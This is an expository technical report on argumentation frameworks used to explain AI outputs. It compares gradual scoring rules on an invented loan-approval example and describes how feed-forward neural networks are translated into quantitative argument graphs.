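# Computational argumentation frameworks for explaining AI outputs with reasons for and against

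## What an argumentative explanation is

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that studies how a machine can handle conflicting reasons. It represents a dispute as a graph in which the nodes are arguments and the edges show which arguments count against or in favour of others. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, have used these graphs to explain why a system recommended a film, classified a document or produced a schedule. An explanation in this form is an argumentative explanation.

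Take a bank whose AI system predicts that a loan applicant will repay. Four arguments bear on the prediction:

- **c**: the applicant will repay the loan.
- **s**: the applicant has a steady income.
- **a**: the applicant has missed payments in the past.
- **b**: the missed payments were a bank error.

Here c is the topic argument, which represents the AI output. The graph has three edges. Argument s supports c, meaning it raises c's standing. Argument a attacks c, meaning it lowers c's standing, and argument b attacks a. A bank error is no reason to expect anyone to repay a loan, so b has no edge to c. Argument b helps the applicant only by weakening a reason against the prediction.

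### Attacks only: Dung's framework

Most formal work on such graphs builds on Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which treats arguments as abstract entities, ignoring what they are made of and considering only their relations to one another. An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of them. It has no support relation, so s is left out for now, and the loan example becomes AR = {a, b, c} and attacks = {(a, c), (b, a)}.

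To decide which of these arguments a reasonable person should accept, Dung first requires that the accepted set be conflict-free, meaning that no member attacks another. {b, c} is conflict-free, while {a, c} and {a, b} are not. But {c} is also conflict-free, and the requirement seems too weak if it allows a set that doesn't answer the attack on c. So Dung adds a notion of defence. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if each of its attackers is attacked by a member of S. Thus c is acceptable with respect to {b}, because b attacks a, but not with respect to {c}.

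The grounded extension is the most cautious set that one can build from these ideas. Dung defines a function F that takes a set S and returns all the arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set that F returns unchanged. In a finite graph one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F over and over:

- F(∅) = {b}, because nothing attacks b.
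- F({b}) = {b, c}, because b answers the only attack on c.
- F({b, c}) = {b, c}, and the process stops.

So b defeats a, and c is accepted. A retrospective from 25 years later, also titled *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, describes the procedure as accepting whatever nothing attacks, then adding whatever the accepted arguments defend, and so on. Dung meant the theory to capture the old principle that the last word wins. In the loan example, b is the last word. Without b, F(∅) becomes {a}, and c is not accepted.

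If the bank denies the error, the denial and b attack each other, every argument in the graph has at least one attacker, and the grounded extension is empty. Dung illustrates the same effect with a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon, who should be a pacifist as a Quaker but not as a Republican; a cautious reasoner concludes nothing. Dung also defines a bolder option, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible conflict-free set that defends all its members. The disputed loan has two preferred extensions, one containing b and c and the other containing a and the denial. The choice of definition can therefore determine whether an explanation is "undecided" or consists of two rival stories.

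"Accepted" is a weaker word than "true". An accepted argument is one that survives the attacks somebody has put into the graph. The retrospective compares this to a person who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing that it is right. Dung's framework also represents every attack as an arrow, which hides differences between attacks. Missed payments are a reason for the opposite conclusion, which specialists call a rebuttal. The bank error leaves the credit record in place but breaks the link between that record and the conclusion, which they call undercutting.

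### Support and base scores

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005) used both attack and support relations in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. A bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation and a support relation, so it can represent the edge from s to c.

Adding support caused a good deal of trouble. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex returned to the subject in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (2013), where they described support as controversial and acknowledged some counterintuitive results. They compared three interpretations of support that other researchers had developed separately. The loan example shows how much these interpretations differ.

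On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts s must accept c, so anyone who rejects c must reject s. The missed payments, by attacking c, would then also count against the claim that the applicant has a steady income, which is absurd. On the necessary reading, c can be accepted only if s is. News that the applicant's employer is about to close would attack s and so defeat c, even if the applicant has ample savings. On the evidential reading, some arguments need no support, and every other argument needs support from one of those. This suits the loan example better, with s as the evidence that needs no support, though a second piece of evidence for c would add nothing to the first.

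What a loan officer means by support is probably looser than any of these. A steady income makes repayment more likely, and a relation of that sort calls for degrees. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, give the general definition. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, is a quadruple ⟨X, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where X is a set of arguments, R⁻ the attack relation, R⁺ the support relation, and τ a function that assigns a base score to every argument. For the loan,

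X = {a, b, c, s}, R⁻ = {(a, c), (b, a)}, R⁺ = {(s, c)}.

The base score τ(x), usually a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of argument x before its attackers and supporters affect it, and the strength σ(x) is its weight afterwards. A scoring rule, called a gradual semantics, computes the strengths from the base scores and the edges. Dung's framework corresponds to the special case with no supports and the highest possible base score for every argument, and the bipolar framework corresponds to the one with both attacks and supports and the same base score for every argument.

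The base scores let the graph distinguish cases that Dung's framework treats the same. If the bank has admitted its error in writing, b should have a high base score. If only the applicant alleges the error, b should have a lower one, and a should keep more of its strength. In the attack-only version, b defeats a in both cases.

The difficulty is deciding where the base scores should come from. Baroni and colleagues mention the authority of an argument's source, or people's votes on the argument. Civit, Rago and Andriella derive base scores from a user's preferences, and tested their method in a robotics setting. An explanation of a model needs a different basis for them, since its base scores ought to reflect the model rather than the user's preferences.

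### How it differs from a list of feature importances

The more familiar way to explain a prediction is to list feature importances. The SHAP method (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives each input feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to the output. For the loan, income would get a positive number and missed payments a negative one. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) observe in their survey, *Argumentative XAI*, that one can read such a list as reasons for and against the output. The list forms a star-shaped graph, with one edge from each feature to c.

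The star cannot represent b well. Suppose the bank's model has an input for disputed entries in the credit file. The list would contain a third number, perhaps a plus for the dispute, next to the plus for income. A reader could not tell from it that the dispute matters only because there were missed payments, or that it should make no difference for an applicant with a clean record. The argument graph shows this through the edge from b to a, but a list that ties every feature directly to the output cannot express a reason about another reason.

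This affects which questions an explanation can answer. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four questions, which are why a system reached an outcome, why it did not reach another one, what would happen if the information were different, and how to change the system so that it gives a better outcome. Feature importances mainly help answer the first. A reader can also use the loan graph to work out what would happen if the story about the bank error were false. Argument a would lose its only attacker, and c would lose its only defence.

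This is useful only if the additional edges accurately describe the model. If the model has no input for disputes, b played no part in its prediction, even if b is a good point in the applicant's favour. An argument graph in which every edge runs directly from a feature to the output adds little to the list except a different layout.

### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations

The 2021 survey by Čyras and colleagues divides argumentative explanations into three types by how firmly the graph is tied to the system.

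| Type | Relation between graph and system | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The system itself decides by argumentation | A film recommender does not suggest *Hulk* to a user called Ana, because an undefeated argument against the film defeats the argument for it |
| Complete post-hoc | The graph is a full translation of a system that does not use argumentation | Web pages and links become a QBAF whose strengths are the scores of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks pages by their links |
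| Approximate post-hoc | The graph captures the system only in part | A graph of supports shows how the variables in a Bayesian network, a model built from conditional probabilities, bear on one another |

An intrinsic explanation is faithful because the argumentation framework it describes is the model that makes the decision. If the bank's software predicted repayment by computing the grounded extension above, b's defeat of a would be a step in the decision. However, this requires the bank to use such software. A post-hoc explanation leaves the existing system in place, but its faithfulness depends on how much is lost in translating that system into arguments.

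Čyras and colleagues add that the division between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations "is not crisp". A later method by van Lente and colleagues (2022) can fall on either side. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method's algorithm learns an argument graph from a classifier's inputs and outputs. The graph approximates the classifier, so it counts as a post-hoc explanation. But it can also classify new cases by itself, and the explanation would then be intrinsic.

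The survey's main table lists 24 approaches: nine intrinsic, nine complete and six approximate. The complete approaches translate systems such as schedulers, decision models and logic programs, whose rules were written by people, so a researcher can prove that the graph matches them. Both approaches in the table that start from neural networks are approximate. Rago and colleagues also noticed more approximation in methods that mainly explain machine learning models than in methods that mainly improve them, and linked it to the general tendency to simplify explanations so that people can cope with them. The guarantees are therefore weaker for the systems that most need explaining than for those that were already fairly open to inspection.

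### Why arguments at all

Part of the motivation came from research on how people explain things to each other. Attribution theory in social psychology treated an explanation as the report of a cause. In *Explaining in conversation*, Antaki and Leudar (1992) examined the explanations in one conversation and found that most of the apparent causal reports served to support a claim. The speakers were justifying what they had said and countering objections, including some that nobody had raised yet. A single conversation is weak evidence for a general theory, but the pattern is familiar.

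*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought a much larger body of social science to AI researchers. It draws prominently on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that explanation is a form of conversation. After working out the cause, the explainer must close a gap in the listener's knowledge by answering the listener's actual question. That question often contains a contrast, such as why the system predicted repayment rather than default. A graph with reasons on both sides at least contains the material for an answer.

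AI researchers also had practical motives. Čyras and colleagues cite the field's existing theory and algorithms, and the freedom to choose what an argument represents, which can be a pixel, a rule, a filter inside an image-recognition network or the assignment of a job to a machine.

None of this establishes that people want to look at argument graphs. One of the rules of conversation that Hilton took from the philosopher Paul Grice is to give no more information than the listener needs, and a graph with several hundred nodes would break it. The loan example also makes it easy to miss the difference between arguing and explaining. An argument gives someone grounds to believe a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation shows them why something happened. The topic argument c is a claim about the applicant, but the system's prediction is what needs explaining. A graph could contain excellent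 reasons to believe that the applicant will repay and still misrepresent why the system predicted it.

The value of the method depends on where the graph comes from, whether it reflects the model, and whether it helps the person who reads it. The graph may come from the system's own decision procedure, an algorithm that extracts it from a trained model, or a language model that writes the arguments, and each source leaves room for different errors. A graph can match every output of a model without resembling the computation behind it. As late as 2024, Rago and colleagues called the lack of user studies to support the presumed benefits of argumentation a "crucial gap".

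## How arguments for and against are weighed

Besides base scores, the loan graph needs a rule for how much the steady income raises c's score and how much the missed payments lower it. Researchers have proposed many such rules, and two well-regarded ones can give opposite results for the same graph.

### Aggregating and adjusting

Most of these rules work in two steps, a structure that Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) made explicit in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*. First, an aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a number, α, which is positive if the supporters dominate and negative if the attackers do. An influence function then raises or lowers the argument's base score according to α, leaving it unchanged if α is 0.

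The aggregation uses the strengths of the attackers and supporters rather than their base scores, so the order of calculation matters. In the loan graph, nothing attacks or supports b and s, so their strengths equal their base scores. The strength of a can be calculated next because it depends only on b, followed by the strength of c, which depends on a and s. Every graph without cycles has such an order. Potyka (2018) showed in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* that a single pass in this order gives all the strengths, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

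### Four rules

DF-QuAD (the "DF" stands for discontinuity-free) is the oldest of the four rules compared here. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed it to fix a flaw in QuAD, an earlier algorithm that engineers had used to compare design options. They explain that under QuAD, an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could abruptly raise it to a comparatively high value.

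DF-QuAD combines the attackers into one number between 0 and 1 and does the same for the supporters. For strengths v₁, …, vₙ that number is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. Write A for the attackers' number, S for the supporters' number, τ for the base score and σ for the strength. Then

- σ = τ − τ(A − S) if A ≥ S,
- σ = τ + (1 − τ)(S − A) if S > A.

The gap between the two sides is thus the fraction of the remaining distance that the argument moves towards 0 or 1.

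Potyka's quadratic energy model, also from 2018, adds strengths instead of multiplying. Here α is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths. With h = α²/(1 + α²),

- σ = τ − τh if α ≤ 0,
- σ = τ + (1 − τ)h if α > 0.

Because of the square, small margins hardly count: an α of 0.2 gives h ≈ 0.04, while an α of 2 gives h = 0.8. (Potyka's technical report has a misprint in the part for positive α, which Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, corrected.)

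The logistic rule comes from Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, and performs the same calculation as a node in a common type of neural network. Every edge has a weight w, positive for a support and negative for an attack, and α is the sum of w·v over all the attackers and supporters. The strength is

σ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − τ)/τ)·e^(−α)).

The rule is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of σ/(1 − σ). It adds α to the log-odds of the base score.

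*Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) introduced the Euler-based rule, which uses the same unweighted sum as quadratic energy and sets σ = 1 − (1 − τ²)/(1 + τe^α).

### Scoring the loan

Suppose the base scores are 0.5 for c (the applicant will repay), 0.8 for s (steady income), 0.6 for a (missed payments) and 0.5 for b (the bank error), with logistic edge weights of 1 and −1. These numbers are invented. The results below and all later calculations on the loan were worked out for this report using the published formulas.

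Under DF-QuAD, b lowers a from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Support for c is then 0.8 and attack is 0.3, so c rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Under quadratic energy, b gives α = −0.5 and h = 0.2, which lowers a only to 0.48. For c, α is then 0.32 and h ≈ 0.093, so its strength is about 0.55. Under the logistic rule, a falls to about 0.476 and α for c is about 0.324, so the strength of c is 1/(1 + e^(−0.324)) ≈ 0.58.

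| Rule | Strength of a | Strength of c | Strength of c if b is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Logistic | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Euler-based | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

All four rules put c above its base score, so the reasons favour repayment under each of them. But the bank error's effect is 0.15 under DF-QuAD and roughly 0.03 or less under the other three. An applicant who asks whether it is worth getting the bank to correct its records would therefore receive rather different advice depending on the rule chosen, and the explanation probably doesn't mention that choice.

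### A reversed verdict

Turning an argument's strength into a verdict requires a threshold. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) treat the threshold as dependent on the use. For a topic argument with a base score of 0.5, the natural threshold is 0.5, since a strength above it means the supporters have outweighed the attackers.

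A second applicant has some savings and has spent several years in the same job, which are two moderate reasons to expect repayment, each with a strength of 0.5. The applicant has also missed payments, which is a strong reason against, with a strength of 0.8. Nobody disputes any of the three reasons, and the base score of c is still 0.5.

- DF-QuAD: the supporters combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than 0.8, and c falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.
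- Quadratic energy: α = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, and c rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04/1.04 ≈ 0.519.
- Logistic: α is again 0.2, and c rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.550.

The Euler-based rule gives about 0.534, so only DF-QuAD turns the prediction down. It does so because its aggregation saturates. The savings bring the supporting side to 0.5, but the years in the job then add only 0.25, and a third reason of the same strength would add 0.125. Under the other rules, each would add 0.5. In the extreme case, which Rago, Čyras and Toni state as a proposition in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, a single argument of strength 1 brings its side to 1, whatever else is on that side. If c has one supporter and one attacker, each of strength 1, adding a hundred more attackers makes no difference.

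Addition has an awkward consequence of its own. Suppose the lone attacker is conclusive, say proof that the applicant invented the job and the savings, and has a strength of 1. The two supporters still add up to 1, so quadratic energy leaves c at exactly 0.5. The logistic rule does the same unless somebody gives the attack a larger weight. DF-QuAD lowers c to 0.375. (A careful modeller would let such proof attack the two supporters as well, which would change the result. A scoring rule can't make up for missing edges.)

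Reversals like this happen only when the options are fairly close. Rago and colleagues describe a simplified version of a real engineering problem, in which designers had to decide whether a building management system or the occupants should control a room's ventilation. Energy savings and the needs of elderly occupants support the management system, though three arguments attack the point about the elderly. One argument supports user control and one attacks it. With every base score at 0.5, the old QuAD algorithm and DF-QuAD's formula both give 0.765625 for the management system and 0.5 for user control. Quadratic energy gives the management system about 0.65, and the logistic rule gives it about 0.66. The designers would have made the same choice with any of these methods.

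One published example of opposite results comes from a calculation error. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) scores a small debate about AI and employment and reports 0.62 under the logistic rule, against 0.41, 0.19 and 0.37 under the other three. The paper's own formula gives about 0.35 for the logistic rule, so the attackers win under all four rules. The second loan applicant's case is a real reversal, but it doesn't show how often reversals occur in practice.

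### Properties that a rule should have

Researchers compare rules in general, rather than on single examples, by listing properties that any sensible rule should have and proving which rules have them. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) single out balance and monotonicity as desirable in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*.

Under balance, an argument's strength should be below its base score if its attackers dominate and above it if its supporters dominate. In the 2020 paper, Potyka splits this into two properties, weakening and strengthening. All four rules satisfy a relative version of balance, which requires two arguments with equal base scores and equally strong attackers and supporters to end up equally strong.

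Monotonicity requires that adding an attacker or removing a supporter never makes an argument stronger. The strict version requires that either change makes the argument weaker, provided that the attacker or supporter has nonzero strength.

Open-mindedness requires that enough strong attackers can push an argument's strength as close to 0 as one likes, and enough strong supporters as close to 1, whatever its base score. Spieler, Potyka and Staab (2021) note in *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* that this is similar to monotonicity. But a rule can be monotonic without being open-minded if each new attacker lowers the strength by less than the last one and the strength never falls below some floor above 0. The Euler-based rule behaves like this, with a floor at the square of the base score.

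Potyka checks the four rules against fourteen properties. One of the most important is duality, which requires a support to raise an argument's strength exactly as much as an equally strong attack would lower it.

| Property | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (weakening and strengthening) | Unless base scores of 0 or 1 occur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
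| Strict monotonicity | Unless base scores of 0 or 1 occur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-mindedness | No | No | Yes | Unless the base score is 0 or 1 |
| Duality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

DF-QuAD's exceptions come from saturation. Once one attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers have no effect. It is less obvious that DF-QuAD fails open-mindedness, and Potyka called the rule open-minded in the 2018 report. That report's definition required only that the influence function can reach 0 and 1. The later definition requires that new attackers can always bring an argument's strength to 0, which they can't do under DF-QuAD if the argument already has a supporter. With one supporter of strength 0.5, attack can exceed support by at most 0.5, so no number of attackers will take the argument below half its base score.

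Quadratic energy satisfies all fourteen properties in Potyka's table and the logistic rule satisfies nearly all of them, but the two can still disagree about how much one strong objection weakens an argument. When an argument and its single attacker both have a base score of 0.9, the argument's strength falls to about 0.50 under quadratic energy and only to about 0.79 under the logistic rule. DF-QuAD gives 0.09 and the Euler-based rule 0.86. The properties rule out certain kinds of misbehaviour, but a large family of rules satisfies them, so they don't settle which rule to use.

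Quadratic energy and DF-QuAD can also differ in their effects on explanation. Kampik and colleagues study ways to measure how much one argument contributes to another's strength. One way is to delete the argument and see how the other's strength changes. They want at least one argument to have a non-zero contribution whenever the topic argument has moved from its base score. With the deletion measure, this holds under quadratic energy but can fail under DF-QuAD. If two attackers of strength 1 reduce the topic argument's strength to 0, deleting either one leaves it at 0, so both have a measured contribution of zero.

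### When strengths do not settle

The calculation so far relied on an order in which every argument comes after its attackers and supporters. A graph with a cycle has no such order. The usual remedy is to start every argument at its base score, apply the rule to all of them at once, and repeat until the strengths stop changing, which does not always happen.

In the disputed loan example, the bank denies the error, so b and the denial attack each other. Suppose both have a base score of 1 under DF-QuAD. In the first round, each has an attacker of strength 1, so both fall to 0. In the second round, both attackers have strength 0, so both arguments return to 1. They alternate forever, so the rule assigns no strength to either of them or to anything that depends on them. If both base scores are 0.5, the strengths go from 0.5 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.3125, and converge to 1/3.

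Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no rule that adds up strengths can make them settle on every graph. Potyka showed that strengths under the logistic rule are guaranteed to settle if W·P < 4, where W is the largest absolute edge weight and P is the largest number of attackers and supporters that any argument has.

The limit of 4 on W·P comes from the slope of the logistic curve, which is never more than 1/4. If two assignments of strengths differ by at most x on any argument, then after one update the sums α differ by at most W·P·x, and the new strengths differ by at most W·P·x/4. When W·P is below 4, each round shrinks the difference, so by the contraction principle the process must converge to a single answer from any starting point. With weights of 1 and at most three attackers and supporters in total per argument, every strength is within 0.001 of its final value after 25 rounds.

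The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since many graphs above the limit also settle. However, Potyka's counterexample shows that the limit cannot be raised much. It has two groups of three arguments, with base scores of 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other. Every argument attacks all members of its own group, including itself, and supports all members of the other group. The weights are 0.7 and −0.7, and each argument has six attackers and supporters in total, so W·P = 4.2. After about 100 rounds, the strengths alternate between two states. The same happens with weights of 0.67 and −0.67, where W·P = 4.02.

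Making a rule more conservative can strengthen the guarantee that strengths will settle; in the extreme case, a rule that ignores all attacks and supports settles immediately. Mossakowski and Neuhaus constructed the first rule for such graphs that always settles. But Potyka showed in the 2018 report that if a rule considers only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter of each argument and adjusts with the Euler-based function, the strengths always settle but no argument can move more than 0.25 from its base score.

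A simpler remedy is to move each argument's strength only part of the way to its newly computed value in each round. In a two-argument example on which DF-QuAD cycles, Potyka found that the strengths still cycled when they moved 90% or 80% of the way, but not when they moved half the way. As the steps shrink toward zero, the rounds give way to a differential equation in which strengths change continuously. As of the 2020 paper, nobody had found a graph on which the continuous version fails to settle, or proved that none exists.

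For the disputed bank error with base scores of 1, half steps bring b and the denial to 0.5 each, where they stay. This seems reasonable for a flat contradiction, but the rule permits other answers. Strengths of 1 for b and 0 for the denial would also stay unchanged under further updates, and so would the reverse. These two outcomes correspond to the two preferred extensions of the disputed loan in Dung's framework. Smoothing leads to 0.5 each because both arguments started with equal strength.

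Many researchers, including Kampik et al. and Ganguly et al., avoid the problem by working only with graphs that have no cycles. Kampik et al. argue that many applications have a hierarchical or temporal order that prevents cycles. This argument is convincing for a graph of features that lead to a prediction, but less so for a debate in which people answer each other's points.

### The double-ReLU rule

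Researchers keep proposing new rules, usually with an example that the existing ones handle badly. Alfano and colleagues object that under the logistic and Euler-based rules, an argument with a base score of 1 stays at 1 no matter what attacks it. Under DF-QuAD, a lone attacker of strength 1 reduces its target to 0, whatever the target's base score.

Alfano and colleagues think that a nearly even split between attackers and supporters should leave an argument close to its base score, and they criticize quadratic energy because it can violate this. Under quadratic energy, a topic argument with a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1 has a strength of 0.2. Adding five more attackers and five supporters, also of strength 1, makes the split seven to five, but the strength stays at 0.2 because the margin is still two.

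Their double-ReLU rule therefore relates the margin to the total. Where α is the usual difference of sums and T is the sum of all the attackers' and supporters' strengths, they compute

δ = α·|α| / T,

with δ = 0 if T is 0. (A variant divides by the larger of the two sides instead.) The strength is

σ = (D(2τ − 1 + γδ) + 1)/2,

where D cuts off any value above 1 or below −1, and γ controls how much the other arguments count relative to the base score. The name refers to the rectified linear unit, a function from neural networks that cuts off values on one side. With γ = 1, two attackers and no supporters reduce the topic argument from 1 to 0. At seven to five, δ is −1/3 and the strength is about 0.83.

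Alfano and colleagues tested this on 600 graphs in which the margin against the topic argument stayed at about two while the number of supporters grew from 1 to 1,000. The distance between strength and base score stayed flat under the three older sum-based rules, but shrank under the new rule and DF-QuAD. The experiment confirms that the formula behaves as designed, but doesn't test whether the design is right.

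They also prove that the new rule has all twelve properties in their comparison. Potyka lists fourteen, and the double-ReLU rule violates the two missing from the comparison. Under one of these, Resilience, a strength can be exactly 0 or 1 only if the base score already had that value. With γ = 1 and a base score of 0.5 or less, a single attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument's strength to 0, which is very close to the fault that Alfano and colleagues found in DF-QuAD. Under the other missing property, Franklin, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. Going from two against none to seven against five adds five such pairs, so any rule that satisfies Franklin must give the same result before and after, which the new rule is designed to avoid.

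(DF-QuAD violates Franklin as well, although Potyka's table credits it with the property. An attacker of strength 0.5 lowers a base score of 0.5 to 0.25. Add an attacker and a supporter that also have 0.5 each, and the result is 0.375.)

I don't mean that either intuition is silly: cancellation is right for some arguments and wrong for others.

If the attackers and supporters are independent pieces of evidence, adding one of each with equal strength should change nothing, because their effects on the log-odds cancel. If they are more like reviewers' opinions, two unopposed objections suggest a consensus, while a seven-to-five split suggests that the question is open.

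The double-ReLU rule can also fail to settle on graphs with cycles, and Alfano and colleagues give an example where it alternates forever. For a smoothed version, they prove that the strengths settle if γ < 2/(3d), where d is the largest number of attackers and supporters of any argument. When d is 6, the guarantee requires γ below 1/9, which gives the arguments very little weight compared with the base score. In practice, larger values often work. With γ = 1, the strengths settled on at least 95% of the graphs in a benchmark of 3,000.

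### What could justify a choice of rule

Three rules produce a favourable verdict for the second loan applicant, and DF-QuAD produces an unfavourable one. The majority verdict should not decide the case, because three of the four rules use the same method of addition.

One possible justification for a rule is that it fits what the numbers mean. DF-QuAD's aggregation is the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. It suits cases where any one reason would be enough, such as several possible guarantors for the loan, where a second guarantor matters only if the first fails. The logistic rule suits evidence that accumulates, because Bayes' rule also adds independent evidence on the log-odds scale. Savings and years in a job seem closer to accumulating evidence, though they are hardly independent. But one graph can easily contain both kinds of reason,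 and each of these rules applies a single formula throughout.

The designers of these methods have made modest claims for them. Rago and colleagues compared DF-QuAD with the algorithm it was meant to improve on and concluded that either may be appropriate, depending on the application. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues, writing about decision support in engineering, called the search for a "universally best" method ill-posed. They wanted experts in the field to compare the methods' assumptions as well as their outputs, and to consider whether a method resembles the way they think. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's judgements follow any of these rules.

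How the choice of rule can be justified depends on whether the explanation is intrinsic or post-hoc. If the bank's software decides by scoring an argument graph, the rule is part of the bank's lending policy. The bank then has to defend DF-QuAD's treatment of the second applicant as it would any other lending criterion, and it can't do so by appealing to the mathematics. If the graph explains a separate model's prediction, a rule that returns the opposite verdict is wrong about that model, so the choice is at least partly testable. Agreement on the verdict is still a weak test, since all four rules gave the same verdict on the first applicant while giving the bank error very different weights.

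The hardest case is a graph with no underlying model to match and no settled policy to follow, such as a set of arguments collected about a disputed claim. A sensible precaution is to score the graph under several rules and check whether the verdict stays the same. The verdict on the ventilation decision does, but the verdict on the second applicant changes, so "too close to call" would be more accurate than either 0.475 or 0.55.

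The same check should cover the base scores, which are often no better justified than the rule. If the missed payments had a strength of 0.74 instead of 0.8, DF-QuAD would also favour the second applicant, and few people could say which number is correct. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online discussions, calls how initial strengths are set a "critical yet underexplored factor" and notes that earlier work mostly used small, hand-made graphs.

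## Turning a neural network into an argument graph

An argument graph can explain a separate model only if its scoring rule matches what the model computes. The logistic rule matches the computation of one large class of neural networks, and Potyka used this to show that a whole network of this kind is a QBAF.

The networks in question are feed-forward networks, or multilayer perceptrons, with an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, then sums the results and its own constant, the bias. An activation function turns this total into the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer.

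### Neurons as arguments

The translation replaces each part of the network with a part of a QBAF.

| In the network | In the argument graph |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Positive weight | Support with that weight |
| Negative weight | Attack with that weight |
| Bias θ | Base score 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) |
| Input value | Base score of an input argument |
| Activation | Strength |

Suppose the bank's network has two inputs, income with a value of 0.8 and missed payments with a value of 0.6. A hidden neuron h₁ has a weight of 2 for income, a weight of −1 for missed payments, and a bias of −1. The network computes 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 − 1 = 0, and the logistic function turns 0 into an activation of 0.5. In the argument graph, h₁ has a base score of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, with income as a supporter and missed payments as an attacker. Their combined effect is α = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. Adding α to the log-odds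 of the base score, which are −1, gives log-odds of 0, so the strength of h₁ is also 0.5.

The same holds for every neuron. Edges run only from one layer to the next, so the graph has no cycles, and one pass from the inputs to the output gives all the strengths. Running the network normally involves the same pass, so the translation is exact, and each argument's strength equals its neuron's activation for every input.

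The term "base score" fits less well. The base score of h₁ is the activation the neuron would have if everything in the previous layer were 0. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, object that a network has no prior view for a base score to represent, since it starts from random weights. Training sets the biases along with the weights, so the base score of 0.27 doesn't reflect how plausible anyone found h₁.

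The layers also exclude an edge that mattered in the loan graph, where the bank error attacked the missed payments. Both would be inputs here, and no edge connects two inputs. But the network could learn the connection through a hidden neuron that missed payments support and a reported bank error attacks. That neuron, which would mean something like "missed payments that nobody has explained", would then attack the prediction of repayment. Intermediate reasons like this are the main attraction of translating the whole network, but a trained network doesn't come with labels for what its hidden neurons mean.

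*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) extends the translation from the logistic function to other activation functions. The translation works for any function that always increases, because one can then recover the bias from the base score. The paper also includes ReLU, a very common function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, but its proof has a gap for this function. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 gets a base score of 0, from which the paper's formula recovers a bias of 0 instead of −1. If the previous layer contributes 3, the neuron has an activation of 2 while the argument has a strength of 3. This is easy to fix by adding an argument that always has a strength of 1 and attacks the neuron with a weight of −1. The gap doesn't affect the paper's measurements, because they compare one network with another.

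With activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which produces values between −1 and 1, an argument can have a negative strength. An attack is an edge with a negative weight, so when the attacking argument's strength is also negative, the product of the two is positive and the attack strengthens its target. A reader who takes the word "attack" literally will wrongly assume that it weakens the target.

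### SpArX: merging neurons that behave alike

Potyka wrote that neural networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". Even a network that is small by current standards, with 54 inputs, five hidden layers of 500 neurons each and seven outputs, becomes a graph with 2,561 arguments and more than a million edges. He also wrote that the connection between neural networks and argument graphs did not seem immediately helpful for machine learning. He saw more promise in combining hand-made argument graphs with trained networks, and in learning base scores and edge weights from data with the usual training methods.

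SpArX, short for "sparse argumentative explanations", shrinks the network before translating it:

1. Run a dataset, such as the training data, through the network and record the activations of all hidden neurons.
2. Within each hidden layer, group the neurons whose activations are similar across the dataset. The distance between two neurons is the square root of the summed squared differences between their activations. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, forms the groups, and the user decides how many there should be.
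3. Replace each group with a single neuron. Its bias and its incoming weights are the averages over the group, and its outgoing weights are the sums.
4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

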